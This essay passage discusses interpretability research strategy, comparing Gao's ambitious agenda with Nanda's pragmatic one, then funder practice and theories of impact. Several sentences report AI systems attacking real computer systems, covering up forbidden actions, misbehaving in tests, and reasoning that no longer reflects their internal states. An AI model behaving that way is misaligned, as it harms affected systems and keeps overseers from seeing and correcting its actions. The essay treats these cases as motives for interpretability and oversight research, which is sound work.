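Four days after Nanda's team published its post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal the team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each printout shows only a little, and the programmer may misunderstand the program as a result. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it is simply well behaved.

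Gao also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of foreseeing which changes will defeat it. Without that knowledge, the developer is like someone who fixes faulty software by switching settings until it works, and has no idea when it will break again. The Sonnet 4.5 case is open to this criticism, because nobody knows whether the same kind of vector will work on a model that represents tests differently.

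Gao agrees with Nanda's team that research needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability has plenty. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. They can also disable everything outside the circuit (the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour) and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Gao finds this encouraging because the field has good measures and much room to improve on them.

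The main evidence is Gao's work on circuit sparsity, which means training new models with so few internal connections that people can trace them. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model, GPT-2 small, works out which person a sentence refers to. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (units that relate words to each other) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the network's other main components. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

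The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Gao's team built models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Greenblatt suggested in 2023 that real success would mean being able to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. But Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated.

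The first commenter on Gao's post thought that full understanding was unattainable in principle, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. Gao might answer that a person need only look up the details relevant to one question. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it, which would again require dealing with all the detail. They could settle for a good argument short of proof, but even that is hard, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often take over its function. The commenter added that anyone who settles for partial understanding is more or less doing pragmatic interpretability.

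This seems right about certainty, but it doesn't rule out partial understanding that is much better than today's. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted people to continue it, partly because it may apply better to future systems. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. Time is the more practical difficulty. Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and to use the lessons from that work to tackle GPT-2. Another commenter who supported the ambitious approach was thinking of research that could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

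### Judging the work by understanding or by use

Gao and Nanda's team disagree largely about what to measure. Gao would measure how completely an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, while Nanda's team would judge even reverse-engineering by what people can do with it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes these as two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for intervention, and warns against mixing them up. Researchers who do interpretability but answer for practical results may be slower than pure engineers, because they also have to study a model's internals, and may learn less than pure scientists, because they are not free to pursue understanding for its own sake.

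The warning applies to some proxy tasks more than others. A rule that every finding must reduce deception by some percentage would prevent a great deal of good science. But a proxy task can also test understanding. If a researcher claims that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make it stop refusing. Nanda's team counts such a prediction as a proxy task and requires only that the question have some connection with safety. The warning does apply to researchers whose managers take "proxy task" to mean "benchmark".

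Orgad and colleagues go further than Nanda's team in judging research by its usefulness. They think the field mainly needs criteria for evaluating its work rather than new methods, and the only uses they count are decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They say they don't want to downplay exploration. Even so, if the field made such uses its core objective, researchers would find it easier to justify a steering vector than Gao's sparse models, which so far have no users outside interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* sensibly replies that people who would rather collect practical results than theories should hope somebody else is willing to take the contrary view.

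The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a way to combine the two measures of success. Much like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to reconstruct activations accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave it to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those agents did better than agents without it. Reconstruction accuracy can be a good training objective even though it is a poor measure of whether the research is succeeding.

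By December 2026, Anthropic had moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

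Recent events explain much of the change. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to that. People therefore needed to look inside the models, and their reasons for doing so were much more specific than any on Nanda's longlist.

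Anthropic's new priorities still include basic science, such as research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* a better way to read the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. They noticed that some positions in a text gave very noisy measurements, and they got better results by discarding them. This is methodical work on a general tool, which they tested by checking whether it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

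### What one field's record can settle

The sparse autoencoder work had a theory of impact, so the fact that two leading teams gave up open-ended ambition for practical goals is not clear evidence in favor of such theories. The researchers hoped to make any activation readable, and they could explain why that would help. But for months they had no test that could have shown them the hope was failing. Trying to build a useful classifier in the first month would probably have saved them time, while writing out the theory in more detail might not have.

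The record also lacks the comparison that Segerie asked for. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved by testing models for dangerous abilities or working on regulation. It is unclear, too, whether Anthropic needed years of ambitious research to produce a steering vector from a pair of prompts. The strongest reason to think it did comes from Nanda's team, which says the field had trained people who were good at working with models' internals. The absence of this benefit from Nanda's longlist slightly favours Ngo's view that people can't foresee the main uses of research, but many other kinds of research could have provided the same benefit.

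The agreement among the teams is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lindsey commented on drafts of both Nanda's post and Gao's, and Nanda commented on Gao's. The teams work in a small field, face similar problems at competing companies, and mostly report on the success of their own tools. Nanda's team denies that it changed course to prove its worth to Google. Even so, agreement among three groups of outsiders who had reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing.

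The practical successes so far are better audits and investigations, which are several steps short of preventing a catastrophe. The discovery that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time was a success at detection, the first of the four steps in the auditing example, but it provides no evidence about the other three.

The judgment also depends on when it is made. In early 2025, Segerie could reasonably say that ordinary methods did everything better, because models wrote out much of their reasoning. By December 2026 that was less true, and tools for reading activations had become more valuable, partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. A funder who had shut down the field on the earlier evidence would have had to rebuild it just as companies began to need it.

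## Who needs a theory of impact, and how explicit it must be

Deciding whether to close down a field takes different reasoning from deciding which experiment to run next. People who argue about whether research needs a theory of impact often have different decisions in mind, and some of their disagreements shrink once they specify which one they mean.

### Who holds it, when and in what form

A researcher, a team or a funder can hold a theory of impact. So can a whole field, if enough people in it share the theory to affect what newcomers work on. They can work it out before a project starts, revise it during the work, or construct it afterwards, when they have a finding and must decide who should hear about it. The theory may be a hunch, a sentence, a chain of steps that a colleague can check, or a number like the one-in-twelve chance in the auditing example.

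| | Who should hold a theory | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie | People who choose between research directions or advise newcomers | Before more people join | A chain worked back from specific disasters, set against the alternatives |
| Ngo | Not necessarily the scientist seeking a breakthrough | Before the discovery | A short reason for studying a deep problem is enough |
| Nanda's team at DeepMind | The team | At the start, and again at a fixed check-in | An obstacle to overcome and a task that measures progress |
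| Nanda, reviewing the longlist | The researcher | Perhaps not from day to day | Several rough ideas |
| UK research councils until 2020 | Every applicant | Before the grant | Two written pages |

Ngo and Segerie could both be mostly right. Suppose a funder has good reasons to want twenty people working on the basic science of neural networks, but none of the twenty can say what their own project will be used for. The funder can answer Segerie's question about the direction, and the scientists have the freedom Ngo wants for them. The remaining dispute is about psychology. Ngo thinks talk of scarcity and comparative advantage makes scientists less curious, and the funder can't easily hide its reasons from applicants.

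### Ten researchers and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) showed why a group may do badly if all its members follow the best available theory. He imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry, when the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, nobody works on Lavoisier's. Then one experiment reverses the figures, and they all switch. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but someone who could assign them to theories would have kept some on each.

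Suppose ten safety researchers can each choose between two methods for solving a problem. If *n* people use the better method, it succeeds with probability 0.6·*n*/(*n* + 1). The worse method succeeds with probability 0.3·*n*/(*n* + 1), so it is half as likely to succeed with the same number of people. Adding people to either method has diminishing returns.

If all ten people use the better method, their chance of success is 0.6 × 10/11, or 54.5%. If eight use it and two use the other, the better method has a 53.3% chance of success and the other has 20%. If the outcomes are independent, both methods fail with probability 0.467 × 0.8 = 0.373, so the group succeeds with probability 62.7%. Moving two people to the other method therefore lowers the better method's chance by about one percentage point and raises the group's chance by about eight.

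| Researchers on the better and worse methods | Outcomes independent | The methods never both succeed | The worse method succeeds only when the better one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 62.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 63.2% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 51.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Kitcher assumed that the two methods can never both succeed, which keeps the algebra short but makes dividing the group look especially good. If the worse method works only in cases where the better one also works, dividing the group is a mistake. The exact split matters much less, since any split from 8–2 to 5–5 gives nearly the same result when the outcomes are independent. Whoever judges the split therefore needs only a rough idea of how promising each method is, but must think hard about whether the methods would fail for the same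 reasons.

A researcher working alone has a 15% chance of success with the worse method and a 30% chance with the better one, so she would struggle to defend the worse method on its own merits. Her case for it depends on what the other nine researchers are doing. If they all use the better method, her switch to the worse one raises the group's chance of success from 54.5% to 60.9%. A funder who scores each proposal separately would miss this benefit.

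Kitcher claims that selfish scientists may divide themselves between methods better than high-minded ones. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, and everyone using that method is equally likely to win it. If all ten scientists use the better method, each has a 5.5% chance of the prize, while anyone who switches alone to the worse method has a 15% chance. Scientists keep switching until seven use the better method and three use the worse. Each then has a 7.5% chance, and nobody gains by switching. In this example, that is also the best split if the methods' outcomes are independent.

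This works only if the prize goes to whoever solves the problem. If jobs and citations go to people whose work impresses a crowded field, ambition will lead researchers to join that field. It can also fail if a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because someone who switches to it alone gains nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the method at once, as a safety funder can by hiring a team. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that institutions, not only an invisible hand, determine whether a community divides its work well.

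Kitcher also assumed that scientists know the probabilities, and defended this as the usual kind of idealisation. University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions led to qualitatively different behaviour. Weisberg and Muldoon proposed another model, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in their argument that this model supports dividing the work. These models show that a field *can* gain when some of its members pursue what looks like the worse idea, but AI safety researchers can't use them to work out how many people should do so.

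### Hits-based giving and portfolios

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described a funder's version of this reasoning, which he called "hits-based giving". A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one that will certainly prevent 500, so a funder who cares about expected value should be willing to make either. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, and he was open to grants that were more than 90% likely to fail. He cited Katharine McCormick, who funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders avoided it.

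He also listed some normally good principles that a funder of this kind should not follow, including having to justify every decision fully in writing. He feared that staff would avoid a good grant if they expected trouble explaining it to the public. So staff argued for a grant internally, and others wrote the public account after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

This approach still required some explicit reasoning. Karnofsky and a colleague had to approve each grant, and they questioned staff about the arguments that seemed most doubtful. His ideal was a grant that excited a trusted, well-informed staff member who had already considered every objection he raised. The funder checked the reasoning privately, and the researcher receiving the money might never have written it down.

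Hits-based giving depends on choosing well. Wildeford (2020), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, worried that a funder with poor judgment would be giving at random, and that famous successes are a biased sample. He offered $1,500 for a study to count the hits. Without such a count, a funder can always say that its failures were among the 90% of grants it expected to fail, so nobody can tell whether it is taking good risks or choosing badly.

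A funder judges the projects in a portfolio together, and the portfolio's risk depends on what those projects have in common. Suppose a funder backs ten projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster, and one success would be enough. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Now suppose that all ten can work only if AI companies act on warnings, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the companies do act, each project independently has a 50% chance of working. Each project still has a one-in-ten chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 20%.

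The funder couldn't learn this from ten probability estimates. Each applicant would need to state in one sentence the assumption most likely to make the project fail, and someone would have to compare the ten answers. For managing a portfolio, a rough statement of what a project depends on can be more useful than a careful estimate of its chance of success.

### Exploring and exploiting

A funder that always backs whatever looks best is exploiting what it already knows, rather than exploring by trying options that look worse to find out whether they really are worse.

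Suppose an established line of research produces 1 unit of good a year. A new line has a 20% chance of producing 3 units a year and otherwise produces nothing, and a one-year trial will show which is the case. During the trial, the funder expects 0.6 units, 0.4 fewer than the established line would produce. Afterwards it can fund whichever line is better, for an expected 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units a year. Over five years, including the trial, the funder can expect 6.2 units, compared with 5 from the established line alone. Over two years, it can expect 2 units either way.

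The gain depends on stopping if the trial fails. A funder who starts the new line and never drops it expects 3 units over the five years, which is worse than not trying it at all. The researchers who run the trial don't need to know how their method would eventually reduce risk, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as failure. DeepMind's time limits do this for a team's projects.

People can also stop exploring too early. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives the example of peptic ulcers. Early evidence against a bacterial cause convinced most researchers, and work on the idea nearly stopped. Bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers. In those years, an explicit theory of impact for research on bacteria would have looked weak next to one for work on stomach acid, even to reviewers who followed the evidence they had.

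*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) studies this problem with simulated scientists who learn from one another. When theories were selected very restrictively, they became less diverse, and the scientists explored less well in the long run. The simulated scientists can hold only one theory at a time and do nothing but fit data, so the result is suggestive at best. The paper also argues more generally that real scientists can't easily check, independently of their own evidence, whether their measures of quality match actual quality, and reviewers of theories of impact have the same difficulty.

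### Two tools for writing a theory down

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers. They use it to explain how their work might reduce an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI systems' general abilities.

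Hendrycks and Mazeika did not want the sheet to require a single chain of causes. They argue that requiring researchers to link their work directly to a particular failure assumes that accidents have one root cause, an assumption that safety engineers in other industries have largely abandoned. Accidents also depend on diffuse factors that reasoning backward from a disaster tends to miss, such as whether managers care about safety, how much a safety feature costs, and how much pressure competitors exert.

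They illustrate this with anomaly detection, software that flags unusual behaviour. It might catch an unforeseen kind of failure. Better detectors could also make inspections cheaper and reduce the false alarms that lead operators to ignore warnings. Requiring a single causal chain from the detector to an averted catastrophe would leave out most of these benefits.

Accepting diffuse benefits makes the sheet more realistic but also easier to fill in, because almost any safety paper can be said to improve the field's culture. A sceptical reader could still ask who would behave differently because of the paper, since that is what a claim about culture most easily leaves out. Hendrycks and his collaborators have completed the sheet for some of their later papers, but most safety papers appear without one.

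*Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop exercise intended for conversation, not publication. The organiser drew up eleven stories about how studying the inside of a model might help, ranging from auditing to showing the public how little anyone understands these systems. Participants chose the stories that excited them most, then took a couple of these and discussed what success would look like concretely and how the plan might fail.

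The organiser had expected people to favour auditing, overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, and extracting knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Before the workshop, three people who gave feedback each named a different favourite, and two of these choices surprised the organiser. At the session, participants were also keen on making models forget things, detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual route, and scientific understanding in general.

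This was one session with people who had chosen to attend, so it is weak evidence about the whole field. But it shows that even a rough statement of a theory of impact can reveal differences in researchers' aims. Two colleagues may run the same experiments for years without noticing that one wants a tool for catching deception and the other wants a theory of learning. They would disagree about when to stop and about whether a result that explained 60% of a model's behaviour was a success. The organiser also suggested sorting existing research by its theory of impact, so that a funder could see which theories had many projects and which had none.

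### What safety funders ask for

Safety funders mostly ask applicants for more than a one-sentence theory of impact but less than a full chain of steps from the work to its impact. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists "theory of change" as its first criterion. Staff consider whether a project has a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether the proposed activities follow from that strategy. They also consider the applicant's record and judgment, and whether the applicant has identified the main ways the project could fail or do harm.

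Coefficient Giving suggests spending no more than an hour on the first form. Applicants who get through spend perhaps two to six hours on a full proposal, so most of the writing is done by people with a real chance of a grant. For research projects, the funder recommends asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This test is close to the lesson of Good's theorem, that information has value only if it could change a decision. Applicants can use it without knowing which result they will get.

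The funder's earlier call for technical research required even less. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) started with a 300-word statement. The funder described the two scenarios that worried it, one involving AI systems at about human level and the other systems far beyond it, and listed 21 areas of research that might help. It marked the areas it favoured, such as using interpretability on realistic tasks, and set a high bar for a few others, such as designing more transparent kinds of model. Applicants might have had to connect their proposals to the funder's scenarios, but they didn't have to develop a theory of impact from scratch.

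Coefficient Giving has since gone further, as its staff have moved from judging applications to looking for gaps themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes fellows who assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, interview outside experts, and then try to persuade suitable people to take them on. These fellows therefore have a theory of impact for a project before they have found a researcher to do it.

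This arrangement spares scientists work they may be bad at, but it also means that a few people's mistakes can affect much of the field. The 2025 call acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money, so if its few dozen staff overlook a research direction, that direction could be left with nobody working on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the judgment among more people. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes one track, worth an estimated $10 million to $20 million, in which six people recommend grants. Karnofsky had argued against dividing decisions among many people because he expected their compromises to produce defensible grants but few extraordinary ones. Several funders who each decide alone would avoid both problems, provided they don't all consult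 the same advisers.

### Britain's compulsory impact statements

British research councils have already required every applicant to state a theory of impact. They introduced the requirement, called "Pathways to Impact", in 2009, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants wrote up to two pages on how they would engage people outside universities and bring about change, and up to 4,000 characters summarising who would benefit. Bournemouth University's *RCUK Pathways to Impact* (2015) records that from April 2015 the councils would fund nobody without an acceptable statement.

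In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at a British and an Australian university about such statements, as Times Higher Education reported. Some described their own predictions as "charades" or "made up stories", particularly in subjects such as theoretical physics and literary theory. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes a British professor on these claims: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

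UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the councils, dropped the requirement from March 2020. EPSRC (2020), the council for engineering and physical sciences, told its reviewers that the statements had been a "one size fits all" approach, that they had changed the culture of research, and that a separate section was no longer necessary. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020) reports in its introduction that an internal memo conceded the information mostly did not "enable us to make better funding decisions".

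After UKRI scrapped its Pathways to Impact requirement, EPSRC's reviewers still had to consider whether a project's methods suited its intended impact, but as part of judging the project's quality. By 2022 UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in proposals again, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement*.

The councils required applicants to write impact statements for a long time, but had no comparison group of applicants who were excused, so nobody can say how much useful work the statements prompted. UKRI credits the statements with a change in culture. In *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes*, Fenby-Hulse agreed that they had encouraged researchers to engage with the wider world but doubted that they had produced significant benefits that would not have happened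 anyway. He blamed the habit of asking what might follow from a single piece of research, and argued that people should instead start from a change they want and ask what they need to know to achieve it.

Other funders have had similar trouble judging the statements. LSE's *Works of fiction* (2020) mentions reports that reviewers at the US National Science Foundation often judge expected impact more or less at random. Britain's main funder of health research kept its impact plans. *Narrator*, by Recio-Saucedo, Meadmore and Ribeiro, examined 36 applications to that funder and drew on interviews with eight people involved. Some plans promised little beyond journal articles and conferences, while others named patient groups or policymakers and set out how to reach them. Although most applicants in health research have an obvious use in mind, some interviewees thought the plan should not affect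 funding decisions. The study found that the plans were valuable for tracking projects once they were under way.

AI safety funders support research for one purpose, and few of their applicants work in fields as far from practical use as literary theory. These applicants should therefore find it easier to say how their work might help than applicants to the British research councils did. But they should also find it easier to make up a plausible account, so a safety funder has no reason to expect more candour than the councils got.

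Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela suggest that reviewers would judge such statements better by looking at what a proposal commits the researchers to doing, since reviewers can't tell whether a promised benefit will arrive. A project that begins with a question from the people who would use the answer, and involves them in collecting the data, is almost certain to produce something relevant to them. For example, one safety researcher might promise that a lie detector will "inform deployment decisions". Another might have agreed with a company's release team on what error rate would make the tool worth using, and arranged to test it on the company's models. Reviewers can verify those arrangements when they assess the proposal.

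### What explicitness costs, and what it buys

The professor who didn't believe his own statement had written a theory to win money. Requiring more detail would have led him to invent more. Competition for funding can also change what researchers work on. *Rethinking the Language of Research Impact* (Toomey, Marder and colleagues, 2026) points out that quick, narrow effects are easier to demonstrate than lasting ones, although studies find that the greater effects tend to come after ten years or more. A researcher whose next grant depends on evidence of impact has a reason to choose a project that will produce that evidence.

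Numbers make a theory of impact look more precise than it is. In the auditing example, four guesses multiplied to 0.084. If each guess could be 0.2 too high or too low, the product could be from about 0.01 to 0.30. A funder who ranked that project below one that scored 0.09 would be relying on a difference much smaller than the error in the estimate.

People also become attached to a theory of change once they have written it. Toomey and colleagues report that teams rarely revise one, and that changing course is harder still when payments depend on the original milestones. They accept that a theory of change can help researchers think about who might use their work, especially those new to the question. But they would rather have researchers "navigate" towards impact by building long relationships with the people who might use their findings. This suits scientists who have years to build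 those relationships, but is less helpful to a funder who must soon choose between applicants they don't know.

The reply is that an unstated theory still guides its owner's work, but nobody can criticise it. Nanda spent one to three hours on the longlist, and it prompted Shah's objection to auditing, the workshop exercise and Segerie's very long rebuttal, all of which helped people see where the arguments were weak. Ngo could in turn dispute Segerie's views because Segerie had published them.

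The longlist drew useful criticism so easily partly because it was a forum post rather than a grant application. Nanda could call an entry half-baked, and he lost nothing when someone showed that it was. The British statements were just as explicit, but a professor who admitted a weak step could have lost the grant. Funders who want researchers to be honest about their theories therefore have to make it safe to admit weaknesses, for instance by discussing a project's weakest assumption after agreeing to fund it, or by letting researchers change course without returning the money.

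Holding several rough theories instead of one carefully derived chain, as Nanda later preferred, also reduces some of the drawbacks. Someone with three reasons to study how models represent deception can give up one without feeling that years of work were wasted. They can also favour experiments that would be useful under all three. Rough theories take little time to write, so there is also less to defend.

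Having several theories, however, can make a project too hard to argue against. A researcher with nineteen reasons to continue can move to another each time one is refuted, for a whole career. Segerie's post was long because the list gave interpretability so many separate defences. A researcher can guard against this by writing beside each theory, in a line or two, the result that would make them give it up. DeepMind's team had not done this during its first months with sparse autoencoders.
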